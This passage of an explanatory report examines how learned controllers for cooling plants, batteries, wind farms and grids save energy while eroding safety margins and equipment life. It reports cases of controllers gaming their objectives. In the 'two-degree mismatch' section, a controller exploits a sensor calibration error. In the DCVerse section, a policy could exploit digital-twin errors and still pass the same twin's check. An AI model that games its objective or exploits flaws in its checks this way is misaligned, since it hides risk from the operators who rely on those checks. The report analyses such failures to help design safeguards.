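4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it instead chose partly at random and favored promising combinations with uncertain effects, so that it could learn from them.

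In the third step, a combination survived only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u.$$

Here $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their ten predictions, and $u$ is an upper limit. The team set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6 °F. The controller keeps the combination if $\sigma$ is 0.3 °F, because the sum is 44.9 °F, but discards it if $\sigma$ is 0.6 °F, because the sum is 45.2 °F.

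BCOOLER kept a safety margin that grew with its uncertainty. By the same formula, the margin shrinks if the networks' predictions converge as data accumulate. A plant could then move closer to its limit over months without anyone changing the limit or the software's settings.

The back-off also covers only errors that make the networks' predictions differ. If all ten are trained on readings from the same faulty thermometer, they can all predict the same wrong temperature. Early versions had another shared fault. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks often based their predictions on the state of the plant alone. Such predictions can't distinguish a safe action from an unsafe one. The team found the fault by testing the networks against a few dozen known relationships, such as the effect of a warmer chilled-water setpoint on energy use. To correct it, they chose the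 networks' inputs more carefully and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own, more varied decisions.

The old rules took over if no combination passed the screening or if BCOOLER violated a limit by more than a tolerable amount. Staff could also switch BCOOLER off, and it could not resume control until someone on site switched it on again.

### What the trials measured

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the old rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both operated under similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads, and left out the first two hours after each handover. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the old rules beforehand, which made them harder to improve on.

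The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller has fewer choices when equipment runs near full capacity. A chiller plant also has the least spare capacity in those hours, so a large average saving may come mostly from times when the plant has more of it.

BCOOLER kept measured quantities within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did, so the savings probably didn't come from extra violations. But the violation rate doesn't show how close the plant ran to a limit without crossing it. As the back-off formula showed, steadier control can move the average closer to a limit without changing the violation rate.

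The compliance rate also depends on where people set the limits. Some limits were so tight at first that both controllers violated them, and the team worked with Trane to correct them. Loosening a limit raises the compliance rate even if every temperature stays the same.

### Limits stricter than the old controller's behavior

The facility managers had never needed to state their limits so exactly. They could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they couldn't list every rule in advance. The team also found it very hard to get them to assign each violation the numerical penalty that Latour's method requires.

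The resulting list was too strict in places. Some limits conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. By comparing the two controllers' decisions, the team also found limits that ruled out actions the old controller had taken and BCOOLER would otherwise have taken too. The team and Trane relaxed those limits.

People loosened limits here because an optimizer was pushing against them, as someone worried about drift would expect. But they could compare the new limits with how the old controller had run the plant. If the new limits stayed within that range, the plant had already run under those conditions, and someone had probably made a mistake when translating the plant's limits into the original list.

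Even so, the plant's exposure could increase. Suppose the old controller let the water reach 46 °F in 5% of hours, and BCOOLER's limit was first set at 45 °F. If the limit is raised to 46 °F and warmer water saves energy, BCOOLER might hold the water at 46 °F for 60% of hours. The plant has run at that temperature before, but those hours are weak evidence about slow effects, such as damp walls, when the building spends 12 times as long in that condition.

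Luo and colleagues give neither the old and new values nor the time each controller spent near them, so the size of any loss of safety margin is unknown. They also made changes that limited what the controller could do. For example, fixed rules decided how many chillers to run, partly because the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead and the team didn't want chillers to switch on and off more than once every two hours.

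### The two-degree mismatch

One episode shows how an optimizer can use up a margin that nobody knew was there. A sensor on the main supply pipe monitored whether the chilled water stayed below its limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C), while each chiller used its own sensor to control its output temperature. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F.

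BCOOLER's goal was to make the supply water as warm as the limit allowed. It learned from the plant's data that it could raise the chiller's setpoint to 47 °F and still get a reading of 45 °F on the main pipe. This was correct given its objective and limits, because the limit applied to the main sensor and the old setting was 2 °F colder than the limit required, due to a calibration error.

The wasted 2 °F had also served as a safety margin, although nobody had planned it and removing it required no approval. If the chillers stopped and the water warmed by 0.5 °F a minute, water at 43 °F would take four minutes to reach the 45 °F limit, while water already at 45 °F would exceed it immediately.

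The new setting was also correct only if the main sensor was accurate. Two sensors that disagree can't show which one is wrong. The possibilities are:

| Source of the mismatch | True temperature at a 45 °F setpoint | True temperature at a 47 °F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The chiller's sensor reads 2 °F high | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| The chiller's sensor reads 1 °F high and the main sensor 1 °F low | 44 °F | 46 °F |
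| The main sensor reads 2 °F low | 45 °F | 47 °F |

In the last case, the old setting happened to keep the water exactly at its temperature limit, and BCOOLER moved it 2 °F past that limit. The plant's records would show full compliance either way, but a reading from a third thermometer would show which case is true.

Repairing the chiller's sensor could also cause trouble. If a technician corrected it while BCOOLER still relied on the old mismatch, a 47 °F setpoint would produce 47 °F water until the controller adjusted or the old rules took over. Sensor readings at one of the plants did jump after a recalibration.

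The same kind of learning can restore a margin. If the chiller's sensor had read 2 °F low, a fixed setpoint of 45 °F would have produced 47 °F water, and BCOOLER would have had reason to lower the setpoint to 43 °F. Learning therefore removes accidental violations as well as accidental cushions. If a plant needs a 2 °F cushion, its staff should build it into the limit the optimizer must meet, rather than rely on a sensor error it can learn to correct.

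### When saving energy moved a plant away from a limit

BCOOLER often set a lower condenser water temperature than the old rules did. This increased the cooling towers' energy use but reduced the chillers' by more. Google's controller similarly learned to produce colder water than usual in winter.

The efficiency gain here didn't come from running the chillers harder. But colder condenser water also reduces the margin above a chiller's minimum pressure difference, as in the plant described at the start. An engineer who tracked only high temperatures would see the temperature margin grow and might miss the loss of pressure margin.

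Operators also learned from Google's recommendation system to spread the cooling load over more machines. Suppose a plant has three identical chillers and needs the output of 1.8 of them. If two run at 90% and one stops, the other can supply only 56% of the cooling needed until the third starts. If all three run at 60% and one stops, the other two can go up to 90% and cover the whole load. Spreading the load leaves no idle machine in reserve, but the spare capacity is available without waiting for a chiller to start.

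Whether running a second chiller saves energy depends on the load. At a BCOOLER site, in similar weather, two chillers used more power than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling, and less when it needed 800. At the lighter load, an energy-minimizing controller would therefore select one chiller, leaving no second machine already running if that one failed.

### Less air at the same temperature limits

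Since 2021, Meta has piloted reinforcement learning to set the airflow at one of its data-center regions. The buildings take in outside air, condition it with mist and exhaust heat, and blow it through the server halls. The software learned its policy in a physics-based simulator, which also let it train on conditions that had not yet occurred in the real buildings.

The pilot cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average. The air had fixed limits of 65 to 85 °F (18 to 30 °C) and 13 to 80% relative humidity, and the company reports that temperatures never left their specified range. It published a profile of the average and maximum temperatures in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in air.

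The savings came from supplying less air than the old controller did. If fan power follows the cube of airflow, a 20% saving needs only about 7% less air. The temperature limits did not change, but airflow also provides a safety margin by keeping the pressure in the cold aisle above that in the hot aisle, which stops exhaust from flowing back to the servers. Meta's training goals included a choice between maintaining that pressure difference and limiting how much the air warms up in the cold aisle. To judge how much margin the pilot gave up, an engineer would need a record of the pressure difference as well as the temperatures. Meta has since begun to extend the method to its other existing data centers.

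### A controller that learned only from records

Offline reinforcement learning (RL) learns a control policy from records of past operation, without trying actions on the plant during training. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied it to two server rooms at a commercial data center in China. The rooms served a large video-sharing site and had average loads of about 550 and 610 kW. The software was trained on 15 to 20 months of records and then set the fan speed and chilled-water valve of each air-cooling unit. The data center's operator let it control four units at first, then six, and eventually all 10 or 11 in a room.

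The 14 to 21% saving is a reduction in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use. In the larger room, that ratio fell from about 6.0% to 4.85% with all the units under the new controller, a saving of a little over 1% of the servers' energy use. The chilled-water pumps' speed and the temperature of the incoming water didn't change noticeably in separate checks, which suggests that the controller didn't simply shift the work to the chillers.

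Zhan and colleagues also published temperature distributions from a test in which they ran the new policy on four units in the larger room for 14 days, then the old controller for 14 days. Both kept the two nearest cold aisles below the 25 °C threshold. Hot-aisle temperatures clustered around 29 and 31.5 °C under the old controller and around 30 °C under the new policy. In a separate comparison of two-day periods, the new policy used less energy than the old controller and kept the cold aisles slightly cooler.

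Here a learned controller saved energy without moving the air temperature toward its limit. It ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves a little further. Fan power falls steeply with speed, so colder air at a lower flow can do the same cooling for less energy. The change left the fans with more speed in reserve but the valves with less room to open further.

The temperature evidence has gaps. The two 14-day periods had different weather and loads, and the two-day curves show the average and spread of several sensors instead of the hottest one. The deployment ran for more than 2,000 hours without a violation, but if each hour were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 13 hours of violations a year, at 95% confidence.

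### Why it stayed cool, and what retraining could change

The controller's objective probably helped to keep the room cool. It penalized each cold-aisle temperature $T$ by an amount proportional to

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,T-25}\right).$$

The penalty is 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. Like the wear term in the earlier example, it starts to grow before the temperature reaches the threshold, so the best temperature can be below the threshold, though a large enough energy saving could outweigh the penalty.

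Zhan and colleagues set the weight of each term in the objective to one divided by the term's average in the old records. A room that had always run at 22 °C would get a temperature penalty about 14 times as strong as a room that had always run at 25 °C. The weight reflects how cautious the previous operators were rather than how much damage heat would do. The training also penalized actions that differed from those in the records, so both the weights and the training carried some of the operators' caution over to the new controller.

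That inheritance could weaken with retraining. Zhan and colleagues point out that their system can collect new data every few months and retrain. The new records would contain the learned controller's own, more efficient actions, so staying close to recorded behavior would no longer keep it as close to how the plant originally ran. If each round allowed the fans to run 5% slower than in the latest records, four rounds would bring them down to 81% of their original speed. The temperature penalty would counteract this, but its weight would also fall if the staff recalculated it from warmer records. Zhan and colleagues report no such drift. Keeping the original records and weights as a fixed reference would guard against it.

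The controller also averaged its latest five outputs to avoid abrupt changes. Because it made a decision every five minutes, a new setting took 20 minutes to take full effect, longer than the ride-through times calculated earlier for a hall without cooling.

### Controllers that plants didn't try

Zhan and colleagues tested rival controllers only on a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because the rivals might not have been safe enough for the data center. They lowered the cold-aisle threshold to 22 °C to make the task harder. Two of the learning methods used less energy but controlled temperature poorly. The new controller had no violations in its six-hour runs. Multiplying its temperature penalty by five or ten did not consistently change its energy use, so making it more cautious seems to have required little extra energy on the testbed.

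Records from working plants come from controllers that people had already judged safe, often with extra restrictions, so they can't show what an ordinary learning algorithm would do with the same freedom. Simulations give some idea. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) found that an RL agent without rigorous safety measures produced too many unsafe temperatures, even with a conservatively low temperature setpoint.

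A common remedy is reward shaping, which subtracts points whenever a temperature is too high, but the agent has to overheat the hall a number of times before it learns not to. Wang and colleagues instead first trained their agent to imitate a conventional controller. When it later began to explore, a model of the hall's heat balance predicted the result of each action. If the model predicted overheating, the software changed the action just enough to prevent it. The model needed only records of safe operation, because the physics still applied at temperatures the hall had never reached.

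In simulation, the method used 18 to 26.6% less total data-center power than conventional control and had 94.5 to 99% fewer violations than reward shaping. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, says this combination of imitation and correction made safety a central constraint in learned cooling control. But the smallest change that makes an action safe usually brings the predicted temperature exactly to the limit. If the agent selects 60% airflow and the hall needs 70% to stay at 32 °C, the software supplies 70%, which prevents the predicted violation but adds no back-off.

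### A 2026 deployment and the comparison between plants

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these safeguards on a real data center's cooling system. Its platform trains various RL policies in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with sensor data. Before an action reaches the plant, the twin predicts its effects, and the software replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. An expert can also review the action, change it or switch to a more conservative policy.

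The system used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional control without violating the data center's service agreements. Zhang and colleagues, of Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, cite surveys in which the share of operators who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Checking policies in advance may reassure these operators, but the system uses the same digital twin to train the policies and to check them. If the twin underestimates a temperature, a policy may learn to exploit the error and still pass the check.

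| Deployment | What the saving refers to | Reported saving | Published evidence about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasparik and colleagues | Energy per ton of cooling | 12%, rising to about 30% | A description of the safety mechanisms |
| Luo and colleagues | Energy used by the chiller plant | About 9% and 13% | Compliance rates comparable to the old controller's |
| Meta | Energy used by the supply fans | 20% | A temperature profile within the specified range |
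| Zhan and colleagues | Energy used by air-cooling units, relative to the servers' | 14–21% | Hot- and cold-aisle temperature distributions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Energy, compared with conventional control | Up to 4.09% | No violations of service agreements |

The savings can't be ranked because they refer to different equipment and baselines. A 20% saving on fans may be less energy than a 4% saving on a whole cooling system. The evidence about limits differs just as much. A record of no violations shows only that the plant stayed within its limits, while a temperature distribution also shows how close it came to them.

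## What happens to equipment wear that the objective leaves out?

A cooling plant can stay within every temperature limit and still wear out early. If frequent compressor starts or constant valve movements save a little electricity, a controller that minimizes energy will use them, because its objective omits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts this for any omitted quantity that competes with the objective. Researchers have tested this prediction on simulated batteries, wind farms and buildings by running the same equipment with and without a wear penalty in the objective.

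### How wear drops out of the objective

Equipment wear brings no immediate expense. *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization* (2025) points out that an operator typically pays to replace a battery only at the end of its life. The electricity bill comes every month, and the person responsible for it may not be responsible for the budget for new equipment. For a building with stationary batteries and electric cars, *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) found that leaving out battery wear made operating costs look 34% lower in summer and 32% lower in winter. The cars and the stationary batteries had different stakeholders, so a saving for one party could mean wear on another's property.

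Designers also leave out wear for convenience. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026) bases its controller's operating reward on electricity cost, on the grounds that capital and maintenance costs are constant for equipment of a given size. The purchase price is constant, but maintenance costs are not if the controller decides how hard the chiller works. *ADAPT* (2026) penalizes abrupt switching of fan-coil units in one building, but its data-center test evaluates only energy and temperature.

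Wear is also hard to measure. Unlike temperature, the remaining life of a blade can't be read directly from a cheap sensor. *WFCRL* (2025), a benchmark for learning controllers in wind farms, had to define a substitute penalty because it includes a simulator that doesn't estimate structural loads on the turbines.

### What wears out, and how

- Compressors wear when they start. Refrigerant migrates, oil has to return and pressures equalize, according to Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*. They call the number of starts a primary driver of mechanical wear.
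- Valves and dampers wear as they move. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) warns that rapid adjustments may bring minimal short-term gains while shortening the life of these parts and of variable-speed equipment.
- Furnaces and gas turbines suffer when their temperature changes. The surface of a thick metal part heats and expands before its core does, and the stress can start cracks after enough cycles. A controller that ramps output up and down to follow prices adds cycles even if it never exceeds the maximum temperature.
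- The blades and towers of wind turbines bend with every gust, and repeated bending causes fatigue.
- Batteries lose capacity through use and through age. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) lists fast charging and discharging, extreme temperatures and long periods at high charge as things that speed up the loss.

Engineers usually add up fatigue as a share of life. If a part can survive $N_i$ cycles of a certain load and has gone through $n_i$ of them, its damage is

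$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i},$$

and its calculated life ends when $D = 1$. The number of cycles a part can survive falls steeply as the load $L$ rises, roughly as $L^{-m}$. With $m = 10$, a common value for composite blades, a load 10% higher does 2.6 times as much damage per cycle.

Battery life depends on the depth of each cycle as well as the number of cycles, and *Multi-Region Optimal Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2026) describes the relationship as non-linear. Suppose a battery lasts for 3,000 full cycles or 10,000 half-depth cycles. The half-depth cycles deliver as much energy as 5,000 full ones. A controller that counts cycles without their depth would choose one full cycle over two half-depth cycles, although the full cycle uses up two-thirds more of the battery's life.

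### A trade that two objectives decide differently

Suppose a grid battery buys electricity at \$30 per MWh and sells it at \$60. It returns 90% of the energy it takes in, so it has to buy 1.11 MWh for every MWh it sells. With a buying price $p_b$, a selling price $p_s$, an efficiency $\eta$ and a wear cost $w$ per MWh sold, the profit is

$$p_s - \frac{p_b}{\eta} - w = 60 - 33.33 - w = 26.67 - w.$$

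A controller without a wear term calculates a profit of \$26.67 per MWh sold and makes the trade. If each MWh sold uses up \$30 of battery life, the trade loses \$3.33, so a controller with a wear term leaves the battery idle until the selling price reaches \$63.33. With one such trade a day for a year, the first controller reports a profit of about \$9,700 per MWh of daily sales while using up almost \$11,000 of battery life.

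A \$30 wear cost is low for a small battery. *Averaging favors MPC* (2025) calculates the wear cost of a €4,000 home battery by subtracting an assumed resale value of €400 and dividing the rest by the 42,690 kWh that the warranty covers. The result is €0.084 per kWh, or €84 per MWh. At that wear cost and the same efficiency, electricity bought at €30 per MWh would have to sell for more than €117 per MWh to make a profit.

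Such averages can also overstate the cost of a trade. If the battery would fail from age in 15 years anyway, and light use wouldn't bring that date forward, a few extra cycles cost the owner little.

### Twenty years of one battery

*Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage* (Xia, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 5 MWh battery in Great Britain that traded electricity and sold fast frequency correction to the grid. The controller knew the prices, taken from 2024, in advance. Each run lasted 20 years or until the battery fell to 80% of its original capacity. A separate, more detailed battery model calculated the aging.

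| How the controller treated wear | Battery life (years) | Lifetime revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 13.8 | 4.02 |
| Capped the number of cycles per day | 15.2 | 4.38 |
| Priced cycling at a constant rate | Over 20 | 4.92 |
| Priced cycling and age at constant rates | Over 20 | 4.60 |
| Priced cycling at a varying rate | 16.6 | 4.76 |
| Priced cycling and age at varying rates | 18.7 | 5.32 |

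Over the battery's life, the best controller earned 32% more than the one that ignored wear. Its average yearly income was 2% lower, at about £285,000 against £291,000, but its battery lasted 35% longer. The controller that ignored wear had shortened the battery's life by years for very little extra income. The ordinary optimum in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's linear programs also gained little for what it gave up.

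An inaccurate price on wear can make a controller too cautious. The controllers with constant rates kept the battery above 80% for the full 20 years but avoided much of the profitable trading. In its first year, one of them committed about 86% of the battery's capacity to a single service that moves little energy. Xia and colleagues put the gain from the more accurate wear model at up to 16%, which is the gain over the £4.60 million version. The gain over the £4.92 million version is 8%.

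These revenues exclude the cost of the battery, and a real controller wouldn't know future prices. The simulation also doesn't let the owner buy a new battery in year 14. But the direction of the result matches an earlier study of a German market that Xia and colleagues cite, in which accounting for aging raised lifetime profitability by 30%.

### Wind farms that trade blade life for power

A wind turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air that reduces the output of the turbines behind it. In wake steering, a controller turns the front turbine slightly away from the wind to push the wake aside. The farm produces more power, but the loads on the turbines' blades change.

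*Economic lifetime-aware wind farm control* (Anand, Braunbehrens and colleagues, 2025) compared six controllers on two simulated farms with a target life of 20 years. For the first ten years, every turbine simply faced the wind, and one turbine built up more damage than expected. Each controller then ran the farm until any turbine part reached its damage limit. The profit figures cover the 20-year target period and are scaled so that the baseline is 100.

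| Treatment of wear after year 10 | Life, 3 turbines (years) | Profit | Life, 9 turbines (years) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, turbines face the wind | 19.54 | 100 | 18.12 | 100 |
| None, wake steering for maximum power | 19.25 | 101.6 | 18.35 | 101.3 |
| Load limit in each wind condition | 19.54 | 107.7 | 18.43 | 101.8 |
| Loads weighted against power | 20.30 | 114.7 | 19.21 | 103.8 |
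| Damage budget for the whole life | 20.12 | 116.6 | 20.02 | 107.3 |
| Damage budget and priced wear | 21.81 | 120.8 | 20.05 | 108.6 |

Maximizing power shortened the small farm's life by about three and a half months and extended the larger one's by almost three, but neither farm reached its target this way. A controller with no wear term can therefore reduce wear by chance, when the way to produce the most power also lowers the loads.

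The size of the profits is uncertain. Anand and colleagues varied their economic inputs by up to 8% and found that profit changed by 3 to 4%. In the open review of *Economic lifetime-aware wind farm control* (2025), one referee expected the uncertainty in some of those inputs to exceed 8%. Another saw no sign that the calculation discounts later income. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar earned ten years from now is worth 46 cents today, so leaving out discounting would greatly overstate the value of the extra years at the end of a farm's life.

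Learning controllers face the same trade-off. In *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained RL agents to steer wakes among three simulated turbines. Without a load limit, the agents raised the blade loads on a downstream turbine and lowered them on the front one. The researchers penalized other agents if the highest load rose more than 10, 20 or 30% above its value under ordinary control. In turbulence absent from their training, the agents with 20% and 30% limits reduced the increase in load, but under the agents with a 10% limit, the load hovered around that limit and sometimes exceeded it.

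These limits are looser than they seem. With $m = 10$, a blade that always ran 10% above the old load would accumulate damage 2.6 times as fast, and one that ran 30% above it would do so almost 14 times as fast. The load estimates also average the wind over ten minutes, so they may miss damage from quick back-and-forth turning.

### Controllers that switch too often

Learned policies often switch back and forth between actions, partly because a small change in a sensor reading can lead them to choose a different action. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) says these oscillations can greatly shorten the life of components. The usual remedy is an action-smoothness penalty, which lowers the controller's score when its output changes.

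*Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) compares policies trained with and without such penalties. In a simulated two-zone building, the penalty cut equipment switching by 60%. If switching were the only cause of wear, the equipment would last 2.5 times as long, but the experiment didn't measure how long it lasted. On some standard test tasks, smoother control lowered scores. A simulated running robot, for example, moved 79% more smoothly but scored 31% lower.

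The penalty that worked best in that study depends on the last four actions:

$$\lambda\,(a_t - 3a_{t-1} + 3a_{t-2} - a_{t-3})^2.$$

It punishes jerky movement heavily. A damper that alternates between 40% and 60% open pays $6{,}400\lambda$ at every step, but one that opens steadily from 40 to 45, 50 and 55% pays nothing, although its seals and bearings still travel. Different penalties also disagree about how a controller should make the same total adjustment:

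| Penalty on each change $\Delta$ | One move of 10 points | Ten moves of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta^2$ | 100 | 10 |
| $\lvert\Delta\rvert$ | 10 | 10 |
| $\ln(1+\lvert\Delta\rvert)$ | 2.4 | 6.9 |

A squared penalty suits a part that suffers from sudden changes, such as a furnace wall. An absolute-value penalty suits a valve that wears with distance traveled, and a logarithmic one is a closer fit for a machine that wears with each adjustment. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* uses both the absolute value and the logarithm, the latter partly to keep the penalty from dominating early training. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) handle that problem by gradually increasing the penalty after the policy has begun to learn its task. They report much less oscillation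 without worse performance, both in simulation and in the real world.

Adding a wear term to the objective doesn't guarantee less wear. In a heat-pump simulation, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey penalized two RL algorithms €0.0133 per compressor start, which is the compressor's €2,000 price divided by its 150,000 rated starts. One algorithm ran the compressor continuously at varying power, but the other started it 2.6 to 4.3 times a day, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 for the conventional controller. The penalty is small, equal to about three minutes of electricity for a 1 kW compressor at €0.25 per kWh. The extra starts did little harm by the study's numbers, since 150,000 starts would last 96 years even at 4.3 a day.

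The smooth policy also used more electricity, and its bill was 11.5% higher than the conventional controller's in the coldest period and 53% higher in the typical one, though it kept the house more comfortable. The study values the avoided wear at up to twice the cost of the extra electricity, but its energy figures imply that the conventionally controlled heat pump averaged only about 10 W. Those figures are probably per square meter of floor, in which case the extra electricity cost far more than the avoided wear. The policy's count of zero compressor starts also depends on treating a compressor as running at 0.1% of its capacity, but a real one may have to stop below 10 to 20%.

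### Pricing wear, limiting moves or setting a budget

Putting a price on wear lets the controller use up equipment life where it earns the most. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* explains that the right price is hard to find because wear today reduces the owner's future revenue, which depends on unknown electricity prices and on how the battery will age. Better measurement helps reduce the uncertainty about aging. *Model Predictive Control of Wind Turbines* (2026) describes a controller that counts stress cycles while the turbine runs and includes the stress history in its objective. A price on average wear can still let damage concentrate in some units. In a 180-day comparison, *Degradation-Aware Model Predictive Control for Battery Swapping Stations under Energy Arbitrage* (2025) found that a simple wear model cut average battery degradation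 by about 17% at a similar profit to a rule-based strategy, but the batteries aged unevenly.

An engineer can limit the rate or number of moves without putting a price on wear. The limit can often come from the manufacturer, as in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which penalizes the controller when an air compressor exceeds its hourly allowance of switches. BCOOLER's two-hour rule for chillers worked in a similar way. But a limit applies equally to valuable and worthless moves. Xia and colleagues' daily cap on cycles added only 28% as much revenue as the best wear price did. A limit can also allow too much total damage. The wind controller with a load limit in each condition missed its 20-year target on both farms because it didn't account for how damage adds up across conditions.

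A fixed damage budget limits total wear, but an optimizer may use all the wear the budget allows. Both wind controllers with a damage budget reached the target. On the small farm, the one without a price on wear used 99.4% of its budget in 20 years, while the one with a price used 91.7% and made more profit. A maintenance budget set in money is a weaker limit because it records spending when somebody repairs a part rather than when the part wears. A manager can stay within it for years by postponing repairs.

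All damage budgets depend on the aging model. If the true load on a blade is 5% above the estimate and the fatigue exponent $m$ is 10, damage builds up 63% faster than the controller calculates. A blade with a calculated life of 20 years would then last about 12, and the controller would show damage within budget until the blade failed.

### When using up equipment is the right choice

An owner can reasonably accept equipment wear when the return is high enough. *Advances in Battery Energy Storage Management* (2026) gives the example of a deep, damaging discharge when electricity is extremely expensive. At a selling price of \$1,000 per MWh, the battery in the earlier example earns over \$900 after wear, so leaving it idle would be a mistake. A high discount rate also favors accepting wear. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, ignoring wear became the most profitable strategy at a discount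 rate of 19.9%, because revenue 14 years away is then worth only 8% of its face value.

This reply works when a failure costs only money and the owner knows how fast the equipment is wearing out, but it doesn't cover parts whose failure can hurt someone. Xia and colleagues note that batteries below 80% of their capacity often degrade faster and carry higher safety risks, which a price based on lost revenue leaves out. *Fatigue reliability analysis of offshore wind turbines under combined wind-wave excitation* (2025) calculates that a turbine with wind and waves from the same direction has a fatigue reliability of 0.855 at its 20-year design life, and that reliability declines sharply afterward. An owner who deliberately uses up the whole design life still needs inspections to find towers that are failing early.

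Helicopter research offers one way to keep this kind of wear visible. *Load Limiting Control for Component Life Extension* (Mballo, Walters and Prasad, 2025) presents a method that calculates how much room remains before a maneuver overloads a critical part and cues the pilot, who can then weigh the damage against the reason for the maneuver.

Lost protection is easiest to miss in equipment that normally sits idle. *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization* reviews proposals to let data centers earn money from their backup batteries by adjusting how much power they draw from the grid, and reports a trade-off between savings and battery health. Suppose a new battery can carry the servers for 5 minutes and the generators may need 4.5 minutes to start, so the battery must keep at least 90% of its capacity. On standby it loses 2% a year, and staff replace it every four years, at 92%.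 If using the battery to earn money doubles the loss to 4% a year, it falls below 90% after two and a half years and reaches 84% by the replacement date. In an outage, it could then run out 18 seconds before the generators took over.

The daily records would show savings and no violations throughout the 18 months in which the backup was too weak. A higher wear price would slow the loss of capacity but wouldn't reveal it. The staff would need to test the battery regularly and stop the trading before its capacity fell to 90%, whatever the price of electricity.

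## What happens when many optimizing controllers share one grid?

A data center's backup battery protects one building, so its owner has good reason to test it. Thousands of companies and households rely on a power grid's protections but don't own them. Each user's controllers can stay within their own limits while the shared protection shrinks.

### Margins that everyone draws on

A grid's frequency, 50 Hz in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in North America, falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Frequency reserve is the generation or demand that can change fast enough to stop the fall or rise. A plant has no reserve against a fall when it is at full output, or against a rise when it is at its minimum.

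Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Voltage support is the equipment's remaining capacity to supply or absorb reactive power.

Users also share the capacity of the lines. Suppose two parallel lines have a limit of 500 MW each and carry 250 MW each, so either could take the whole flow if the other failed. Five generators then each sell another 20 MW. Each line now carries 300 MW, still well below its limit, but if one fails, the other has to carry 600 MW, which is over its limit. None of the generators has broken a limit, and none could have seen the problem on its own meters.

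Grid operators look for such problems by studying the whole network. According to *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007), transmission in developed countries is highly reliable largely because engineers keep margins against a chosen set of likely failures. Rare combinations of failures outside that set can still start a blackout.

### One price change, 100,000 chargers

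Suppose 100,000 electric cars are plugged in, and their 7 kW chargers all start when the price drops at 10 pm. Demand jumps by 700 MW at once, about the output of a large power station. If each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about 10,000 start each minute, and demand rises by 70 MW a minute. The number starting each minute varies by chance by only about 100 chargers, or 0.7 MW. Demand still ends up 700 MW higher, but generators have ten minutes to raise their output. The average car starts charging five minutes later, which postpones about 0.6 kWh of charging.

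In Britain, the *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require this delay for charge points sold for homes and workplaces. The default is a random delay of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. Chargers must also be capable of delays up to 1,800 seconds, which would cut the ramp in the example to 23 MW a minute.

A company must be able to change the maximum delay remotely, so the protection depends on a setting that someone can change for many chargers at once. According to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a guide by the charger maker myenergi, the delay also doesn't apply to chargers providing demand response, in which a company changes customers' charging to help the grid. A prompt response is useful in an emergency, but the company then has to stagger its own commands, because the 700 MW jump would return if it released all 100,000 chargers in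 the same second.

Random delays may not prevent appliances that postpone work from catching up at the same time. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research on refrigerators, heaters and similar devices that wait whenever the grid's frequency leaves a set range. Small and medium frequency swings became less common, but large ones became more likely because many postponed tasks could resume together, even with random restarts. Letting devices in a group coordinate nearly eliminated the large swings.

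Carreras and colleagues simulated a grid with 400 nodes and 617 lines, in which devices postponed sudden bursts of demand when total demand was high and restarted them at random when it was low. This reduced the number of blackouts without making the largest ones more likely. But when the bursts were big enough, many of the remaining blackouts shifted to the night and early morning, when the postponed demand came back.

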